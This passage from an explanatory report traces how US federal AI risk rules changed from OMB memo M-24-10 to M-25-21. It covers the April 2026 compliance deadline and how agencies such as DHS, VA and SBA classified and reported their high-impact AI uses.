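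Shah mainly objects that DHS kept using powerful immigration tools after finding that they affected people's rights and could produce biased or mistaken results. M-24-10 allowed this if the agency applied the safeguards or obtained an extension. Shah also criticizes DHS for certifying its own compliance, which the memo allowed if the reviewers had not helped develop the system. But the memo required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and Shah reports that DHS would not tell people or their lawyers about the Hurricane Score's output. DHS had classed the score as rights-impacting because it informed such decisions, but it may have reasoned that the officer made the decision and the score was only one factor.

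## The 2025 replacement and its April 2026 deadline

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed OMB to write M-24-10. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required a revision of the memo, as the government technology news site FedScoop reported in *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* (2025). M-24-10 stayed in force until 3 April 2025, when Russell Vought, OMB's new director, rescinded it and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. Agencies then had until 3 April 2026 to put revised safeguards in place.

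Revoking the order did not cancel the memo, because the order had only instructed OMB to write it. OMB issued the memo itself, relying also on statutes that a president cannot revoke. Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), noted that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. Just Security wrote soon afterwards that the memo "remains in place, at least for now". Trump's second order also suggests that M-24-10 survived, since OMB would have had nothing to revise if his first order had already cancelled it.

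### What became of the extensions

The longest extensions under M-24-10, including the five at DHS, were to run until 1 December 2025. Vought replaced the memo about eight months before that, so no full one-year extension expired while M-24-10 was in force.

M-25-21 does not mention the extensions, but replacing M-24-10 ended the requirements they had postponed. The deadline for the new practices was four months later than the longest extension, so an agency with a full extension probably gained four months if its system also met the new definition. This is an inference from the two memos. OMB does not seem to have said publicly whether it still expected agencies to carry out the plans in their extension requests, or how many of the 206 uses ever met the original practices.

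Systems without an extension also got more time. M-25-21 requires agencies to document the practices within 365 days and then to discontinue any use that does not comply, but it gives no separate date for the second step. FedScoop read the 365 days as covering both steps, and the memo's table of actions supports this by allowing 365 days to implement the practices. On that reading, AI that agencies should have stopped using in December 2024 could run without all the safeguards until April 2026.

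### The two memos compared

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered AI | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Main test | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Same |
| Who can rule that a presumed use is not covered | The CAIO personally, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO in writing |
| Waivers | CAIO finds that a practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same |
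| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, on conditions |
| Noncompliant AI | Stop using it until it complies | "Safely discontinue" it |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and mitigate harmful disparities | Describe data on protected classes and any planned mitigation; monitor for possible violations of civil rights law |
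| Adverse decisions | Notify the person | No specific duty |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Pilots only, when possible |

M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to services, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. This covers much the same ground as the old rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories combined, but no longer mentions the climate or environment. Merging the categories widened some protections. For example, M-24-10 required a route to human review only for rights-impacting AI, but M-25-21 extends this requirement to safety systems.

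Under the 2025 memo, agencies still had to test AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep people accountable for its use. An independent reviewer inside the agency still had to examine the impact assessment, and an official now also had to sign it to accept the risk. Agencies were to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk, whereas M-24-10 had left more of the decisions to the chief AI officer (CAIO).

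The new list of presumed uses has fifteen entries. Brookings and FedScoop both noticed that it no longer mentions elections or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, though these uses are still covered if they meet the definition. The test for when the presumption applies has also changed, which is less obvious. Under M-24-10, AI only had to "significantly influence" a listed activity to be presumed covered, and the CAIO then had to justify removing it. M-25-21 applies the presumption only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency could read the text as letting it skip the presumption altogether. But another passage requires written documentation whenever a use in a listed category falls outside the definition, which suggests that Vought did not intend that reading.

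The largest new exemption is for pilots. An agency can skip the minimum practices for a pilot of "limited scale and duration" that the CAIO certifies, but it must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The memo sets no maximum length or number of users for a pilot.

Brookings' commentary on the new memo contains three mistakes. It dates the memo to 15 April 2025 and the deadline to 15 April 2026, but Vought signed the memo on 3 April 2025, so the 365-day deadline fell on 3 April 2026, the date FedScoop also gave at the time. It also describes the public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, but Young had already required agencies, in nearly identical wording, to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification.

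### Continuity, with less protection against discrimination

Brookings concluded that OMB had chosen to reinforce the Biden-era system instead of dismantling it. CAIOs, their interagency council, agency governance boards and public inventories all remained, so the staff and procedures agencies had built up in 2024 were still useful. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also thought the memo kept the core requirements on paper, but told FedScoop it was unclear how faithfully agencies would follow them. Anex-Ries was particularly worried about the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group Trump had set up.

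This fairly describes the administrative structure but fits the protections for individuals less well, and Brookings did not discuss the protections that Vought removed. Agencies no longer have to measure whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, or check whether it uses other attributes as proxies for race or age. M-25-21 still commits agencies to mitigating unlawful discrimination, and civil rights law still applies, but an agency that never compares error rates between groups may not detect discrimination.

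M-25-21 would not have required the demographic comparison that DHS made before approving ICE's Hurricane Score in 2024, although the department could still have chosen to make it.

M-25-21 also weakens the right to appeal by dropping the duty to notify people. Under either memo, someone whose application an agency rejects with the help of AI can ask for human review, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell them that AI contributed to the rejection. Other laws may still require the agency to explain its decision.

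### What agencies reported before the deadline

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop found about 20 plans (*Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). All but three described a waiver process or an intention to develop one, and none reported an approved waiver.

A 43-day government shutdown delayed publication of the 2025 inventories from December to 28 January 2026. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, OMB's combined list had 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. VA accounted for 215 of the high-impact uses.

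Government Executive reported that total uses grew by 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower figure. Government Executive compared the total with the 1,757 uses on OMB's first 2024 list. Growth is about 70% when measured from the 2,133 uses on the updated 2024 list, the number that ExecutiveGov used in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Even the 70% figure overstates the spread of AI, because NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly by reporting research projects it had previously left out.

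Covered uses rose more slowly, from 351 to 445, and VA accounted for 70 of the additional 94. Their share of all uses fell from about 16% to 12%. NASA's research projects explain part of the fall, but without NASA the 2025 share would still have been about 14%. A change in the reporting rules should have raised the share, if anything, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify some common commercial products without listing each use but still required them to list every high-impact use individually.

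Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four high-impact uses. Many said that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this definition "extremely narrow" in comments to FedScoop. Friedler, who had worked on M-24-10, said that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover far more systems, including some that barely affect the outcome, but it would leave officials less room to argue.

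DHS used the phrase to exempt ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir. It reasoned that ELITE only outputs standardized addresses, as FedScoop reported in its coverage of the department's January inventory. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes an app, apparently ELITE, that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. An address is not itself a decision, but it could determine whose home agents visit. Froude argues more generally that DHS wrongly relies on human review to keep its tools out of the high-impact category.

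### What happened on 3 April 2026

Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the fullest account of the results, though it relies on agencies' own statements and inventories.

The Department of Labor said it had implemented all the practices and had paused or discontinued "any use case that did not meet federal standards". It did not name any, so there may have been none. Its updated inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. VA also said it had complied, and it filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirements. The memo told agencies to stop using noncompliant AI, which VA may have done with these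 four systems, but FedScoop did not report VA's reasons.

Other claims of compliance did not fully match the inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring procedures were still in progress and the independent review was not complete. The State Department had retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot, and the entries for its other two gave no information about appeals. GSA said it had not needed to terminate any uses, but its inventory did not sort them by risk.

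Two agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did so for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which left the department with no deployed high-impact uses. The change may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system, and the agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses.

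FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. As in 2024, agencies relied much more on classification than on waivers.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security (DHS) neither responded to FedScoop nor posted an update. DHS had been operating at limited capacity during a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

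### DHS reports in July

DHS posted its update in July 2026, FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It is unclear whether the other four have posted theirs. DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the information on safeguards. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening between April and July with the uses that had previously lacked that information.

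Some entries became less informative. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the description of its safeguards. ICE reclassified a license plate tracking tool as a pilot, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted fields that had read "in-progress". The pilot label could exempt the tool from most of the practices, but ICE would have to show that its use was limited in scale and duration. The inventory gave no justification for the change.

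DHS also corrected some earlier omissions. It reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed the translation tool as not yet deployed.

ICE retired two high-impact uses, the Hurricane Score and a tool for screening résumés. DHS did not explain either decision to FedScoop. Wirtschafter guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. The deadline may have contributed, but DHS had already found in 2024 that the score met M-24-10's stricter requirements on discrimination, so noncompliance is not the obvious explanation.

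### M-25-21 since the deadline

M-25-21 still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. OMB does not seem to have issued a replacement, and other agencies were applying the memo in late summer and autumn.

On 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, advised agencies that several common hiring tools are generally not high-impact. These include AI that writes job announcements, evaluates applicants or checks files before an offer, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). Hiring is on M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result.

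Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM tried to respect this by relying on the quality of the review, not just the presence of a reviewer. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but told Alder that AI recommendations about a candidate would logically have a large influence on the hiring decision. OPM's reasoning works best when an official reads every application in full. If the official reads only the ten that the AI ranked highest, nobody has independently reviewed the rest.

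An agency that reports no high-impact uses may still have some. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, covered a September report by SBA's inspector general, which found that the agency had not implemented a process for identifying such uses. SBA had also left a Palantir pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and detecting fraud against government services is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Proper certification could have exempted the pilot from the practices, but it would not have changed whether the use was high-impact. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

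DHS revised its AI directive in September to align parts of it with M-25-21. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the department had removed or edited language on promoting equity and had let its CAIO waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center called the waiver power a loophole "big enough to drive a truck through". In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

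The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's two grounds should still limit when the CAIO can waive a minimum practice for high-impact AI. Those grounds do not apply to prohibitions that exist only in DHS's own rules.
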